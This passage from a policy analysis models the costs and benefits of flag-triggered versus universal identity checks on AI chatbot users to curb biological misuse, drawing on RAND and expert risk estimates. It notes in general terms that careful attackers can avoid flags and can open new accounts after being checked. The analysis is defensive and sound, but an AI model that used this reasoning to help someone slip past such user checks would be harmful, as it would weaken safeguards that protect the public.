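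L is hard to estimate. RAND puts the loss to the EU from a DNA order that a company rejects or a customer never places at about €1,000 (range €100 to €3,100). The average chatbot user probably loses less, so suppose L is $100. Adding the gate to flags is then worthwhile if stopping one dangerous user is worth more than about $32,000. That value would have to exceed about $2.3 million to justify replacing the gate with universal verification, or about $594,000 to justify going straight from flags to universal verification.

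A single value of L is a simplification, because some users who fail a check lose a few answers and others lose the whole service. The cost c should also include the time that people who pass spend on the check. If a check takes five minutes, universal verification uses about 83,000 hours of users' time and flag-triggered checking uses about 840.

### When the same people evade flags and checks

A dangerous user who avoids a flag by taking care over what he asks will probably also take care over his documents, which would make him more likely to pass a check than other dangerous users. The example so far has left this out by treating flags and checks as independent.

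Suppose 70 of the 100 dangerous users are careless and 30 are careful. Flags reach 56 of the careless users (80 per cent) but only four of the careful ones. The check stops 68 per cent of the careless users who face it and 8 per cent of the careful ones. Overall, flags still reach 60 of the 100, and a check on all 100 would still stop half.

| | Careless (70) | Careful (30) | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
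| Flag-triggered checking | 56 × 0.68 = 38.1 | 4 × 0.08 = 0.3 | 38.4 |
| Universal verification | 70 × 0.68 = 47.6 | 30 × 0.08 = 2.4 | 50.0 |

Checks triggered by flags now stop about 38 dangerous users instead of 30, because most of the flagged users are ones the check can stop. Universal verification still stops 50, so the number of extra users stopped by checking everyone falls from 20 to about 12. The number of additional checks and the number of honest users who fail them stay the same. The break-even value of stopping one dangerous user therefore rises from about $594,000 to just over $1 million.

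In general, the number stopped is N × d × (average a × average s + the covariance of a and s). The covariance measures how much a and s rise and fall together across dangerous users. It is zero in the first version of the example and 0.084 in the second, which accounts for the 8.4 additional people stopped. Under universal verification it is always zero, because everyone has the same chance of facing the check.

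In this version, universal verification checks all 26 careful users whom flags miss, the patient attackers it was meant to catch, but stops only two of them. Most of its gain comes instead from the 14 careless users who happened not to raise a flag.

The gate's result depends on which ten dangerous users it misses. It stops 49 if they are all careful people who make do with the general service, and 43 if they are all careless. In the first case, checking the other 950,000 users would add less than one.

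The correlation could also run the other way. A dangerous scientist with genuine credentials might raise flags easily and then pass the check. Suppose the 30 people who are hard to stop are scientists like this, and 27 of them raise flags, along with 33 of the other 70. Checks triggered by flags would then stop only about 25 people, and universal verification would stop about 25 more. Careful amateurs seem more common than malicious professionals, but nobody knows the proportions, and the professionals may be more dangerous.

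RAND's model of DNA screening similarly separates naïve attackers, who don't know that screening exists, from strategic ones, who look for a way around it.

### Deterrence and repeat attempts

A check can also deter people before they try. If universal verification deterred ten careless users from signing up, the total it prevents would rise from 50 to only about 53, because the check would have stopped most of those ten anyway. If it deterred ten careful users instead, the total would rise to 59, because the check would have stopped few of them, though this also gives them less reason to fear it.

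Repeat attempts matter more, and they favour universal verification. The example assumes that a stopped user doesn't try again, but a flagged user who is asked for a passport can open a new account. If each dangerous user can make three attempts, and the attempts are independent, flag-triggered checks stop about 11 people instead of 38. Universal verification still stops 50 if a person can't get a second identity, and about 22 if they can get a new one for each attempt. Checking everyone therefore stops between 11 and 39 more people than checking only flagged users.

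These figures probably understate how well flags work. Developers can link some new accounts to old ones by payment card or device, and a project that needs months of help is set back each time it has to start again. The figures still show that a flag rule works badly unless it is hard for someone who abandons a check to return with a new account.

In RAND's model, strategic attackers try one route after another until one works or they run out. Mandatory screening throughout the EU would therefore stop an estimated 35 per cent of attacks, with most of the rest succeeding through foreign suppliers. Tying the rules to research funding would stop an estimated 6 per cent, and voluntary guidance 1 per cent. Benefits rise faster than coverage because attackers refused by one supplier can turn to any other that doesn't screen.

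In the worked example, by contrast, each extension of coverage adds less benefit than the one before, because the example contains only one service. A developer that verified all its users while its competitors verified none would be like a DNA company that screens its orders when most others don't. If half the people it stopped found an equally capable model elsewhere, every benefit in the example would halve. The case for universal verification is therefore stronger as an industry-wide rule than as one company's policy, though the rule would not cover downloadable models.

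### Very large harms

A break-even value of $1 million is small compared with the harm a pandemic can cause. RAND values the harm to the EU from one on the scale of COVID-19 at between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. Stopping one dangerous user would be worth about $1 million if it had a one in 12 million chance of preventing $12 trillion of harm.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose. It estimates that the yearly chance would rise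 from 0.15 to about 1 per cent if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards. That increase amounts to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion of harm.

RAND based its own figure of about 1 per cent a year on the specialists' forecast, so the two estimates are not independent. It also calculated that mandatory DNA screening would stop being worthwhile if the true chance were below 0.06 per cent a year, or if the events it prevented cost less than €1 trillion.

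People who might cause such an epidemic are much rarer than the example's 100 in a million. Righetti estimates that, among people with the skills to make a virus, about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try in a given year, and about 0.01 per million people without a science degree. The plausible range for each group extends at least ten times higher. At 0.3 per million, the break-even value rises from $1 million to about $340 million. Even a one in 35,000 chance of preventing $12 trillion of harm is worth that much.

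So universal verification passes this test even when dangerous users are extremely rare, provided that it stops some of them. But when the possible harm is that large, almost any safeguard with some effect would pass, so the developer has to compare universal verification with other uses of the same money and patience. Better checks on flagged users, a gate around more models, or DNA screening might each prevent more harm. The people capable of causing an epidemic are also likely to be careful, and universal verification stopped only about two more careful users than flag-triggered checks did.

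### What nobody has measured

The example's conclusions depend on inputs of very different quality:

| Input | Value in the example | Nearest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users | 100 per million | Estimates that rest on judgement, for epidemics only |
| Honest users flagged | 1% | Wybitul's 0.85%, a share of conversations and not of users |
| Dangerous users flagged | 60% | Error rates on test prompts, not on people |
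| Reach of the gate | 5% and 90% | None |
| Cost of a check | $2 | Prices for identity checks; estimates for legitimacy checks in DNA synthesis |
| Honest users failed | 10% | 10.5% to 53.1% for identity checks |
| Dangerous users stopped | 50% | None |
| Link between evading flags and passing checks | Zero, then positive | None |

No published study measures the share of dangerous users that a check stops, though the results of all three rules depend on it. Acelas and colleagues came closest, but they did not evaluate the final decision to ship or refuse an order. Fatima and colleagues measured only how often genuine people fail. If a check stopped 5 per cent of dangerous users instead of 50, all three rules would stop a tenth as many dangerous users and still fail the same number of honest ones.

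Research may never settle how many dangerous users there are. Righetti says this estimate requires subjective judgement and will be harder to improve than the others, partly because public records leave out plots that the police foiled or the plotters abandoned. Two of the other inputs should be easy to find, because any developer that flags and checks users can count how many it flags in a year and how many of those who fail the check later prove to be honest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published those numbers for biology.
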